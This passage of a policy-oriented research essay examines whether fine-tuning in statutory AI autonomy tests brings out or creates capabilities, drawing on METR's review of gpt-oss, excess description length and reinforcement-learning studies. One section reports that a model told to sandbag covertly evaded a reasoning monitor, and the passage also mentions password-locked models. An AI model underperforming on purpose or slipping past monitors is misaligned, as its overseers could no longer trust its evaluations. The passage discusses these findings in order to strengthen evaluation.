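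### The missing autonomy experiment, and METR's review

Wallace and colleagues left out AI self-improvement, the category closest to an autonomy test. It is one of three categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking severe risks, along with biology and cybersecurity. To reach the "High" level in self-improvement, a model would have to help every OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would. Wallace and colleagues argued that gpt-oss was not close to this level and that more fine-tuning was unlikely to change its agentic abilities much. They expected little hidden ability to remain because OpenAI had already trained the model on many software engineering and research tasks.

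They did not test that expectation by training the model further on such tasks. The cybersecurity result makes the expectation plausible, but hacking challenges are a different kind of work. The distance from the threshold was also specific to that model. OpenAI rated its newest model High in this category in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). A developer can no longer assume that its best model is too far from the threshold for a modest gain to matter.

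METR reviewed the method before the release. Its recommendations had to concern better elicitation or additional tests for catastrophic risks, and OpenAI had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days. METR worked from an early draft, details of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on a different model, o4-mini. It made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR counted eight, plus one partly addressed, which may explain the difference.

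OpenAI was more willing to improve the training than to add tests. It carried out five of METR's seven recommendations on elicitation, including all four urgent ones, but only two of the six on further evaluations. It partly addressed one recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biological and chemical risks, but did not disclose them. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review. METR says the process did not alter its conclusions, although OpenAI had it remove one reference to the confidential draft. A legal test would need a more independent check and a public threshold.

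### Why other models gained much more

Experiments on models with less agentic training make the gpt-oss result seem less surprising. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, went from 22.0% to 64.0% on SWE-bench Verified after training on tasks from real software projects. The paper also reports that these tasks worked better than a large volume of purely synthetic ones. In *ProCUA-SFT*, UI-TARS 7B, which got worse when trained on human trajectories, rose from 26.3% to 45.0% on OSWorld after one pass through the 93,000 synthetic trajectories.

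OpenAI had done much of this kind of work on gpt-oss before releasing it. The table compares scores on SWE-bench Verified, but the projects used different scaffolding, so differences of a few points mean little.

| Model | Agentic training added by the researchers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | None | 22.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | Training on real software tasks | 64.0% |
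| SWE-Master-32B | Imitation | 57.8% |
| SWE-Master-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 61.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 60.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | None | 62.4% |

Training took the Qwen model to roughly the level at which both gpt-oss models started. A developer that has already trained its model on large numbers of agentic tasks has made the easy gains itself. A few thousand more examples won't add much to a model that can already read an error message, rerun a test and revise its plan, but they may greatly improve one trained mostly to answer questions in a chat window.

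This makes it hard to set a standard allowance for fine-tuning. A statute that added 10 points to every as-supplied score would overrate some models and badly underrate others. Developers could also take advantage of a test done without fine-tuning by delaying agentic training until after the test.

The same training data can also lead to different results. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) describes a model with 72 billion weights that solved 48.6% of SWE-bench Verified after fine-tuning on 5,016 trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Another team's model, with 32 billion weights, reached 40.2% with the same data. The larger model had already practised software repair broken into fixed steps. This may have helped it learn more from the trajectories, but the comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of its size.

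Training methods have also improved quickly. In June 2025, *SWE-Dev* (2025) reported 36.6% on the same benchmark for a model with 32 billion weights. By April 2026, the comparison table in *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) listed a score of 62.4% for an imitation-trained model of that size. Some of the improvement may come from better base models, but if a regulator wrote one year's training method into law, outsiders could be getting much better results from the same model the next year.

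### Whether the gains carry over to other tasks

General agentic fine-tuning is useful only if practice on one sort of task improves performance on others. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) distinguishes new tasks in a familiar environment from environments in which the model has never trained. Most of the improvements above are on new tasks in a familiar environment. The SWE-bench faults were new to the models, but the models had already practised software repair.

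There is some evidence that training in one area can improve performance in others. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model to predict how an environment would respond to an action, such as what a command would print, using only data from command-line sessions. Its score rose from 32.8 to 47.0 in that area, from 52.0 to 63.5 in software engineering, from 20.2 to 32.0 in web search, and from 53.5 to 58.5 in the use of other tools. The gains appeared within the first 10 training steps. The model was not completing tasks, however. An agent that can foresee the result of a command should choose better commands, but these scores don't measure whether it does.

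*C-World* (2026) comes closer to a test of action. Its researchers fine-tuned models on only 1,170 samples from 50 tasks, covering just the first round of each task, when the agent has to work out what the user wants and find the right tool. On MCP-Universe, a benchmark that uses real-world tools, these models held up well, while models trained on far larger datasets got worse. So a small, well-chosen dataset can be safer than a large one. But choosing the right first tool is only a small part of an eight-hour task, and none of these experiments shows how much general practice would raise scores on such tasks.

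The gains invented for Model M, 8 points from general fine-tuning and 19 from task-specific fine-tuning, are therefore only one possibility. If M's developer had already trained it as heavily as OpenAI trained gpt-oss, both gains might be close to zero, and M would stay below the threshold under every rule. If the developer had done very little agentic training, M might easily exceed the threshold after either kind of fine-tuning.

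### What developers do now

Developers rarely report task-specific fine-tuning in their own safety tests. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a former OpenAI employee argues that companies underestimate risks by not testing versions trained to show a dangerous ability. At the time, only OpenAI had committed to testing such versions, and there was limited public evidence that it was doing so. A commenter who had worked on early plans for dangerous-capability tests in 2022 recalled that everyone had agreed fine-tuning would eventually become an important part of them. He was sad that it still wasn't the norm almost three years later.

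In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared eight companies' published practices with the EU Code of Practice. The Code requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and gives fine-tuning as one example. For Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, the institute found no mention of elicitation methods. The other three companies reported a good deal of elicitation, but little of it involved training:

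- Anthropic, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, reported flexible limits on computing, scaffolding, tools and repeated improvement of prompts. It also used "helpful-only" variants, which have little or no training to refuse requests, in its tests on weapons.
- OpenAI, for GPT-5, reported repeated attempts, tools and some custom training, such as helpful-only variants. It did not specify which evaluations used which technique.
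- Google DeepMind, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, reported scaffolding, tools, prompting and repeated attempts. In tests of machine-learning research, it compared 43 runs of 45 minutes with 16 runs of two hours.

A helpful-only model is fine-tuned to stop refusing requests, which gives it no extra practice at planning or recovering from errors. Models seldom refuse ordinary software work, so on an autonomy test made up of such work, the difference between a helpful-only model and one that still refuses would probably be small.

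OpenAI's more recent documents follow the same approach. *GPT-5.6 August Updates* explains that the company runs capability tests at maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, is more cautious. It lists scaffolding and prompting among the elicitation methods and describes the results as a lower bound, since more prompting or fine-tuning could bring out further abilities. Maximum effort gives the highest score for one setting of the existing model, which is very different from the highest score anyone could get from it by any method.

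The Astra card covers five self-improvement evaluations, which are closer to an autonomy test than anything else in it. One has the model find real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments that took experienced researchers hours or days to solve. Astra solved 78.05% of these, below OpenAI's threshold for High. OpenAI describes no task-specific fine-tuning of Astra for any of the five evaluations. Another evaluation gives Astra a small open model, a single high-end processor and five hours to train the model to score higher on a benchmark. As models get better at this, an evaluator could have them do some of the work of fine-tuning.

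The card also reports that when researchers told Astra to underperform and hide it, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors on a multiple-choice test and none on a set of software tasks. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra underperforming covertly. These results are not evidence that Astra does this unprompted. But if monitoring can't rule out deliberate underperformance, an evaluator has more reason to train the model before the test, using the task-specific fine-tuning that Taylor and colleagues recommend.

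Anthropic relies on a broader judgement. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, concludes that the model is far from able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers. It cites internal measures that show no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI, and external testing with consistent results. The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* says Anthropic's higher-level autonomy evaluations have drifted from formal tests to "what are largely vibe checks" because the models keep getting top scores on the formal tests. Relying on such judgement works only if people trust the company making it. A statute would need tasks difficult enough for strong models to fail some of them, because fine-tuning cannot change the legal result for a model that already passes without it.

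## Telling elicited ability from taught ability

Task-specific fine-tuning takes Model M from 38 completed tasks to 57, well past the threshold of 50. M's developer can object that the 19 extra tasks belong to a system the evaluator manufactured. The objection has three premises:

1. The statute asks what this model can do.
2. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the evaluator has scored a different model.
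3. With enough training, almost any model would pass.

If all three are true, the score of 57 is evidence about the evaluator's training and has little to do with M.

The statute's wording determines whether it concerns only this model. A law that classifies a model by what it does as delivered concerns only this model, but the Senate bill from Hawley and Blumenthal goes further because it includes a phrase about easy modification.

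The claim about weights is true. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) identify a language model by its architecture and weights, so on their view the models before and after fine-tuning are different models. But they add that if the fine-tuning needs very little computing power compared with the original training, its success is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. An engineer can learn about a batch of steel bars by bending one until it breaks, even though the broken bar no longer resembles the others. The trained copy can likewise be evidence about M, whether or not the law treats the two as the same model.

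The claim that almost any model would pass holds only for very large amounts of training. M's developer started with random weights, which could do nothing, and trained them into M. Harding and Sharadin see no difference in kind between that process and fine-tuning. An evaluator with a developer's budget could therefore turn nearly any model into one that passes, and the score would mostly reflect the budget. A smaller budget might not be enough. OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss on hacking challenges barely changed its score on harder ones. So the objection is a good reason to limit the training but not to forbid it. The evaluator still has to show that the training was too slight to have created the ability.

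### When a model has a capability

In everyday speech, a person can do something if they would succeed when they tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt this idea to models, saying that a model can do something if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries" across a range of suitable problems. Background conditions include the prompt, the scaffolding and the sampling procedure, which is the rule for picking each next word from the model's probabilities. "Trying" means only that an attempt at the task is the best explanation of the output, and doesn't imply that the model has a mind.

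The reliability condition excludes luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every word at random. It could produce a correct proof by chance, but nobody would conclude that it can do mathematics. Allowing for different background conditions addresses the opposite mistake of judging a capable model incapable. A poor prompt can make such a model fail, as bad light might make an expert on Ming vases miss a forgery. The condition about trying excludes coincidence. If a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for 23 + 34, its answer will be correct only because it repeated the number it was given.

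They suggest telling an attempt from a coincidence by changing the question and watching the output. A relevant change, such as replacing 23 with 24, should alter the answer, but an irrelevant one, such as writing "plus" for the symbol, should not. An evaluator could check M's gains from fine-tuning similarly. If M has learned to repair programs, it should still succeed after someone renames every variable, and it should produce a different repair for a different fault. A model that has memorised one repair will probably fail at least one of these checks. On agentic tasks, the evaluator would have to compare whether the repairs worked rather than whether the text matched, because an agent rarely takes exactly the same steps twice.

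### Four ways training can raise a score

**Removing refusals.** The developer's objection is weakest when fine-tuning stops M from declining some tasks or pausing to ask permission. This training changes how often M tries, and Harding and Sharadin's account implies that it usually leaves M's ability unchanged. They argue from the reverse process, in which developers use human preferences to train a model to refuse harmful requests. Training a model to refuse makes few changes to the weights, and the usual algorithms penalise large departures from the original model. A little fine-tuning undoes the training, and some prompts get round it.

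A model would be harder to classify if no prompt could get it to try a task. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that their definition might credit such a model with an ability it could never use. They suggest that the definition could also require some suitable action to be practically available to the model, meaning that the model has a real chance of producing it. A regulator worried about theft would still want to know about the ability.

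Suppose M writes its commands in a format that the scaffolding can't read. Instead of training M, the evaluator could write a short program that translates the commands. Harding and Sharadin count such software as a background condition, so if M completes the task with the translator, it already had the ability. Fine-tuning M to write the commands in the right format only does the same job as the translator.

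Harding and Sharadin would treat sufficiently complex scaffolding as a change to the architecture, which creates a new model. A translator that also chose which file to edit would be doing part of M's work. A developer who accepts elaborate scaffolding in the test but rejects all fine-tuning therefore can't object only that the evaluator built part of the system, since that is true of the scaffolding too.

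**Sharpening an occasional skill.** Suppose M repairs a certain kind of fault in only one attempt out of 20. If the attempts are independent and a program can check whether a repair works, 100 attempts will produce at least one success more than 99% of the time. M is reliable under those conditions, so there is a good case that it already has the ability and that fine-tuning reduces the number of attempts it needs.

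The case that training only elicited the ability is much weaker if nobody can tell a good result from a bad one, or if one failure ruins the job. If an agent deletes the customer's database on its first attempt, a success in the next 99 would not make up for it. For work like that, having the ability mostly means being reliable, and the training supplied that reliability.

**Installing a missing skill.** Suppose the test involves a company's private programming language, which M has never encountered. No prompt or tool gets M to write a working program, but after training on 5,000 examples it succeeds regularly. Before the training, M had the ability to learn the language, which is different from the ability to use it. Similarly, a person who has never studied Finnish may be able to learn it but can't yet work as a Finnish translator.

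Here the developer is right about what M could do, but that doesn't necessarily settle M's legal status. A legislature may choose to restrict models that can easily acquire an ability as well as models that already have it, though it would then have to specify how easily.

A single training run will often do several of these things. An evaluator who trains M on software repairs will probably remove some bad habits, teach it some of the expected format and improve some of its existing skills, and perhaps also teach it new ones. The evaluator can't tell from the final score which of these changes produced it, so separating them takes evidence from the training itself.

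### Measuring how much a model learned

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose a way to get that evidence. A model that already has an ability mainly has to learn when to use it, while a model without the ability has to learn the skill itself. Excess description length (EDL) measures, in bits, how much generalizable information the model learned during training.

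The calculation uses the loss from supervised fine-tuning, measured in bits. A loss of 1 bit means that the model gave the correct answer a probability of 1/2. At 2 bits the probability is 1/4, and at 3 bits it is 1/8. The evaluator records the loss on each new training example just before the model learns from it. When training ends, the evaluator measures the final model's average loss on separate examples of the same kind. EDL adds up the differences:

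EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on training example i before the update, and L is the final test loss. The sum includes only the model's first pass through the data, even if it makes several passes.

Suppose M trains on four examples, with losses of 3.0, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5 bits, and its final test loss is 0.5. Then

EDL = 2.5 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0 = 3.1 bits

Suppose another model also starts at 3.0 and ends at 0.5, but its loss falls in a straight line over 1,000 examples. Its average loss during training is 1.75, which is 1.25 above the final figure, so its EDL is about 1,250 bits. Although both models start and end at the same loss, the slower one took in about 400 times as much information. It probably had to learn the skill itself, while M probably needed only to learn what kind of answer the task required. Donoway and colleagues give the example of "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "2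 × 2" and "a simple addition problem" are all reasonable replies. A single training example can be enough to show a model that can already add which kind of reply to give.

The name comes from data compression. If a sender and a receiver have identical copies of M and update them the same way, the sender can transmit the four training answers in 5.1 bits, the total of the losses. The final model would need only 2.0 bits to encode four new answers. The 3.1-bit difference is the information that training added to the weights.

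The sign of elicitation is a low EDL together with a large improvement in performance. A low EDL alone doesn't prove that the model already had the ability, because a model that learns nothing also has a low EDL. When the training answers are random, for example, EDL is near zero however long the training lasts.

Donoway and colleagues also expect EDL per example to fall steadily in elicitation as the training set grows, because each further example adds less. In teaching, it may rise at first, because the model can't do the task well until it has encountered most of the skill's parts. If a skill has 20 separate parts and each example contains one at random, it takes about 72 examples on average for every part to appear.

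Learning a format can distort these figures. Models usually pick up the layout of an answer quickly, so the loss drops early for reasons unrelated to the skill. In the four-example case, suppose that an unfamiliar command format caused 2.0 bits of M's loss on the first example and 0.1 on the second. Subtracting those amounts leaves losses of 1.0, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and an EDL of only 1.0 bit. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer, or converting all outputs to a standard form. This is easy enough for a multiple-choice question, but a command in a trajectory is both format and a decision, and separating the two would take judgement.

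EDL also depends on the training algorithm. Suppose the evaluator trains M on the same four examples but makes smaller changes to the weights at each step. The losses on the first pass are now 3.0, 2.0, 1.3 and 0.9, and further passes bring the final test loss down to 0.5. EDL is now 5.2 bits, although neither M nor the data has changed. The order of the examples can matter too. A regulator who sets a limit in bits would therefore also have to specify how the evaluator trains the model.

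EDL also reflects average performance, so it could hide the rare but dangerous skills that concern a regulator. If training saves M one bit on one task in 50 and nothing on the others, the average saving is only 0.02 bits per example, even if that one task is the dangerous one. The theory so far covers only supervised fine-tuning, and Donoway and colleagues say that extending it to reinforcement learning will need more work.

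### How little training can bring out an ability

Greenblatt and colleagues found with password-locked models that a small amount of training can recover an ability researchers have hidden. In an ordinary model, nobody knows beforehand whether the ability is there. *Bits That Count* (2026) uses EDL to distinguish eliciting an ability from teaching it. It reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked a large share of the model's maximum performance.

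Donoway and colleagues summarise companion experiments on Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion weights, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a smaller model, TinyStories-1B. In the most persuasive experiment, the researchers first taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with ordinary operators, and then trained it on the target task. The information it needed for the target task fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and its EDL began to follow the pattern of elicitation. So the measure responds to prior ability, at least when researchers control what the model has learned.

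The experiments also tested LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The added weights have a limited capacity, and beyond a certain amount of information LoRA does worse than training the whole model. That limit was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable weight for elicitation and above 1 bit for teaching.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) trained far fewer weights, as few as 10 to 100 chosen at random. This recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model, which had only been trained to predict text, and the same model after full fine-tuning. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of weights. At 32 bits each, 100 weights store at most 3,200 bits, so most of the recovered skill must have been in the model already. Some of the improvement may have been in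 formatting, though, since pretrained models often don't lay out their answers in the expected way.

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, also from 2025, casts doubt on the developer's claim that almost any model would pass. It reports fine-tuning three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on as few as 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model. The version with 32 billion weights recovered substantial reasoning performance, while those with 1.5 and 7 billion improved little or got worse. LoRA also worked on the 32-billion models while training only 0.03% as many weights, so their advantage wasn't simply that they had more weights to train. The smaller models' loss on validation examples improved even though their reasoning scores didn't, which is a reason not to rely on a loss-based measure like EDL alone.

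The tasks in *Bits That Count* are arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. The experiments with 29 solutions cover mathematical and logical reasoning. None of this work tests long agentic tasks, so we still don't know whether a few bits could unlock eight hours of unattended software work.

EDL might also be misleading on such tasks. M could have a high loss on another agent's recorded trajectory just because M would have opened the files in a different order. Learning that agent's habits would then look like learning a skill.

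### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

For reinforcement learning, researchers have mostly compared the trained model with the base model, the same model before that training, by counting how many problems each solves at least once in many attempts, say 256. If the base model solves as many as the trained one, the training mainly made existing successes more frequent, but if it still solves fewer, the training may have added an ability.

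In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when given 128 attempts at each. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt success on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share the model could solve in 256 attempts.

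Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it can solve. In an invented example with two problems, the base model solves each in 2% of its attempts. After training, it solves one in 60% of attempts and never solves the other, so its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 2% to 30%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model has a better than 99% chance of solving each one, while the trained model can still solve only one.

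Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models could solve in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had answered 25 of these hardest problems correctly, and it had at least one sound solution to 24 of them.

They also found that learning from a stronger model did extend what a model could solve. A model trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning solved considerably more problems than its base model, regardless of how many attempts each was given. An evaluator who trains M on a stronger model's trajectories is therefore easier to accuse of creating the ability than one who reinforces M's own successes.

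Two papers from 2026 partially support Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small mathematics model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the original model solved all 29. The model had learned mostly format from short training, although longer training also modestly improved its reasoning.

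*Select and Improve* (2026) describes an experiment that controlled which methods a model knew before reinforcement learning. The researchers fine-tuned models to solve problems by working forward, by working backward, or by either method at random. After reinforcement learning, the models that knew both methods did better because they had more strategies to choose from. Models that knew only one method levelled off on harder problems, at about 60% for forward reasoning and 50% for backward. Reinforcement learning still helped these models apply their method to problems with 6 to 9 steps, up from 2 to 5. A similar gain could move a model past the threshold on an autonomy test without teaching it a new method.

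Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, accept that ordinary reinforcement learning rarely extends the range of problems a model can solve. In their tests on five models, it lowered average success within 256 attempts by 0.5 percentage points. To give each model more successes to learn from, they fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond its limit, then applied reinforcement learning. After three rounds, success within 256 attempts was 9.8 points higher than for the base models. They also cite work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended the range.

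This result complicates any rule that identifies elicitation by counting examples. The three rounds of 20 solutions total 60, not many more than the 29 that brought out reasoning in the large Qwen model. But most of the training came afterwards, in the reinforcement learning, which a count of demonstrations would miss.

Yue and colleagues had suggested that their models might have gained more by interacting with an environment over many turns, as agents do. Zhai, Shao and colleagues tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), using a model with 7 billion weights that could use a search tool for up to five rounds. The most demanding questions needed two linked searches, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Given 64 attempts at each, the base model solved 77 of 100 such questions and the version trained with reinforcement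 learning solved 81. A version trained to imitate expert trajectories for the same training problems solved 73.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extended what the agent could do, but the evidence is thin. The trained agent solved five questions that the base model never did and failed one that the base model had solved. If neither version were better, chance would still produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The comparison with imitation is firmer, with nine questions that only the reinforcement-learning version solved and one that only the imitating version did. Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain to a shift towards the existing strategies that more often led to correct answers, which is fully consistent with the view that reinforcement learning only sharpens existing skills.

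In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) report a more consistent advantage for trained agents on four interactive benchmarks, including programming, database queries and a grid game. The agents stayed ahead of the base models as the number of attempts increased, but their lead shrank, and on some tasks reversed, when the researchers allowed only a few turns.

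Zhu and colleagues put the base and trained versions of one model in the same situations on the programming tasks. The trained version chose the better next action only 46.8% of the time, but this rose to 67.3% after the researchers inserted a mistake. From those faulty positions, the trained version completed the task in 38.5% of cases and the base version in 22.9%. In a separate analysis on command-line tasks, the base model assigned the trained agent's individual actions nearly as much probability as its own. But it assigned the trained agent's complete successful trajectories far less probability than the trained model did.

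Small improvements at each step can greatly raise an agent's chance of finishing a long task. If a task takes 100 steps and any mistake makes the attempt fail, training that raises the agent's accuracy per step from 95% to 99% raises its completion rate from about 0.6% to about 37%, even if it teaches the agent no new kind of step. Learning to recover from mistakes has a similar effect. Whether the training added an ability depends on whether "ability" means taking the steps or finishing the task, and an autonomy test measures finishing the task.

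### Reading a difference of degree

Training can make a model slightly or much more reliable, and it can supply one missing part of a skill or most of them, so there is no point at which eliciting an ability becomes teaching it. But the clear cases are far apart, as the difference between 3.1 and 1,250 bits in the invented example suggests, and a regulator may not need to classify every gain.

Suppose the evaluator gives the original M 64 attempts at each of the 19 tasks that the task-specific training added. M completes 14 of them at least once and never completes the other five. With the 38 tasks that M completed as supplied, the total is 52, so the regulator could class M as autonomous without relying on any task that the original M never completed. If M completed only eight of the 19, the total would be 46, and the decision would depend on the tasks most open to the developer's objection.

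The method takes a lot of computing, since it requires 1,216 runs of eight-hour tasks. A single success may be a fluke, so the evaluator should read the transcript and try M on an altered version of the task. A lack of success isn't conclusive either. If M completes a task in 1% of attempts, the chance that 64 attempts will all fail is about 53%.

The speed of M's improvement is easier evidence to collect. If most of the gain comes from the first 30 trajectories and the next 5,000 add little, M probably had most of the ability already. If the score climbs steadily throughout, the training probably taught M something substantial.

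The evaluator could also give an older, weaker model the same training. If that model crosses the threshold too, the developer is right that this training would let almost any model pass. If it stays far below the threshold, as the smaller Qwen models did after training on the 29 solutions, M's higher score is probably due in good part to what M could do, or nearly do, before the training.

Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring how hard an ability is to elicit by the computing power needed to bring it out. A regulator could use that figure even if the two sides never agree on whether M had the ability before the training, because it also indicates how much computing power someone with a stolen copy of the weights would need to get the same result.

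## Choosing the training data and the amount of training

Training Model M on 50 successful repairs costs about the same whether M or a stronger model made them, but M's score after training would mean something different in each case. M's own repairs contain only methods it already uses, while a stronger model's may contain methods M would never have found, so part of any gain would come from the other model. A statute that limits the amount of fine-tuning therefore also has to limit the kind of data.

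### Ranking the data by how much outside ability it brings in

The table starts with the data that brings in the least. "Easy modification" refers to the wording of the Hawley and Blumenthal bill.

| Training data | What comes from outside M | What the trained score shows | Use in a legal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of tool format | How to write a command | What M can do once the scaffolding can read its commands | Accept |
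| M's own successful attempts | The choice of which attempts to copy | What M can do if it works as well as it sometimes does already | Accept if M had no hints |
| Practice environments with automatic checking | The tasks, and a pass or fail for each attempt | What M can learn by trial and error | Accept up to a cap |
| Human demonstrations | Experts' methods | What M can learn from skilled people | Accept a small set if the law covers easy modification |
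| Trajectories from a stronger model | Another model's methods and knowledge | How much of that model's ability M can absorb | Report as a separate score |
| Solutions to the test tasks | The answers | How much M remembers | Reject |

Format training is the easiest to defend, because the examples can be as simple as opening a file, running a program and submitting the result. *PROOF-Gen* (2026) reports that training on filtered trajectories raised tool-call accuracy by 25 percentage points but didn't improve task completion for any model on any benchmark.

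Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an open model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, without demonstrations from people or stronger models. Before this training, the model solved about 11% of SWE-bench Verified, and its main problem was badly formatted commands. The researchers had it attempt each of 7,249 practice repairs ten times. They kept the 6,548 attempts that passed the projects' tests, about 9% of the total, and trained the model on them once, ignoring any steps that caused a format error. They then applied reinforcement learning in two stages, with longer attempts in the second.

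| Stage | Solved on one attempt | Solved at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| As supplied | 11.4% | 31.0% |
| After training on its own successes | 20.5% | 43.0% |
| After the first stage of reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 54.6% |
| After the second stage | 39.0% | 58.4% |

After training on its own successes, the model still solved fewer tasks in one attempt than the original model solved in ten, which fits the view that this training mostly makes occasional successes more regular. After reinforcement learning, the model solved more tasks in one attempt than the original had in ten. The original might have caught up with a hundred attempts, so the result doesn't prove that reinforcement learning added an ability. But it gives a developer more reason to object to reinforcement learning than to training on the model's own successes, so reinforcement learning needs a cap.

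A model's "own" attempts can also contain outside help. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) describes training GLM-4.6, an open model, on 239 long trajectories it had produced itself. The model's average over six benchmarks rose from 44.1% to 47.5%, and its score on Toolathlon, a test of tool use, rose from 15.7% to 23.1%. The paper attributes these gains solely to the model's own exploration. However, a grader had compared each attempt with the code that human developers had written, and gave the model written feedback for up to three revisions. This feedback could have carried information from the correct solution into the trajectories. *From Scoring to Acting* (2026) discusses a more explicit version, in which a model with extra information teaches the same model without it. An evaluator who wants a score based on M's own work should collect the attempts under test conditions and use the checks only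 to keep or discard them.

Practice environments require suitable tasks, even though they don't give the model a method to copy. Evaluators may be able to generate these tasks. In *R2E-Gym* (2025), a model trained on 400 trajectories from synthetic software problems solved 27.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 28.0% when it was trained on 400 trajectories from real problems.

Skilled people can do things that no current model can, so human demonstrations could in principle teach the model being fine-tuned more than a stronger model's trajectories could. But demonstrations are expensive, so an evaluator might have only a few dozen for eight-hour tasks, while a stronger model can produce tens of thousands of trajectories.

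Even a few dozen training examples can have a large effect. In *LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), four doctoral students worked with GPT-5 on 78 software and research tasks until they completed each one. Training on the resulting trajectories raised GLM-4.5's average on AgencyBench, a set of ten long tasks, from 45.1% to 73.5%. On other benchmarks, without the command-line environment, the average rose only from 48.7% to 50.0%, so most of the gain seems to have been in working with tools over many steps. Some of the gain may also have come from overlap between the training examples and AgencyBench, since both include building a Gomoku game. Because people and GPT-5 worked together, nobody can tell from the score whose skills the model learned.

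Training on a stronger model's output is called *distillation*. Yue and colleagues found that it can extend the range of problems a model solves, and *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) examines why by comparing a small mathematics model with two distilled versions. DeepSeek had trained one on 800,000 responses from its R1 model. These responses probably contained new knowledge as well as better ways of reasoning. The researchers trained the other to pick up R1's reasoning patterns without any new knowledge. This second version did better than the original when each had only a few attempts, but the original eventually overtook it as the number of attempts grew. The researchers conclude that distillation extends a model's ability only when it brings in new knowledge.

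Training M on a stronger model's trajectories might only make it more reliable at familiar work. But an evaluator would struggle to show that thousands of trajectories contained nothing new to M, and the developer could reasonably dispute a restriction that depended on them.

There is still a case for using a stronger model's trajectories, because researchers have published large sets of them and anyone who steals M could download them. Testers who ignored them would underestimate what the thief could build. But a thief who can run the stronger model has little need for M, unless that model is available only through a company that could cut off access. Reporting a separate score for M trained on these trajectories lets a regulator consider this risk without attributing the other model's ability to M. A single demonstration can also help check for sandbagging, as Taylor and colleagues found.

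### Ways to cap the training

A cap on the number of examples is easy to enforce, but examples vary widely in size. The daVinci-Agency trajectories average 116 tool calls each, so 239 of them contain nearly 28,000 calls. A small number of examples can also add a lot of skill from outside the model. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that distillation from a small number of examples can beat reinforcement learning on the same base model. *Fine-tuning with RAG for Improving LLM Learning of New Skills* (2025) cites an experiment in which 500 trajectories from GPT-4 raised a small model's success rate on tool-use tasks by 77%.

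Computing power is a better measure of effort. The usual unit is the GPU-hour, one hour's use of one of the processors that run AI models. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) considers what an attacker could do with 8 hours on an H100, a high-end processor. One round of training a hacking agent on its own successes took 7.1 GPU-hours: 1.68 to collect the successes, 4.30 to train and 1.12 to test. A cap should include the computing power used to collect the data. Otherwise, an evaluator could use a large amount to generate trajectories with another model and count only the small amount used in the final training step.

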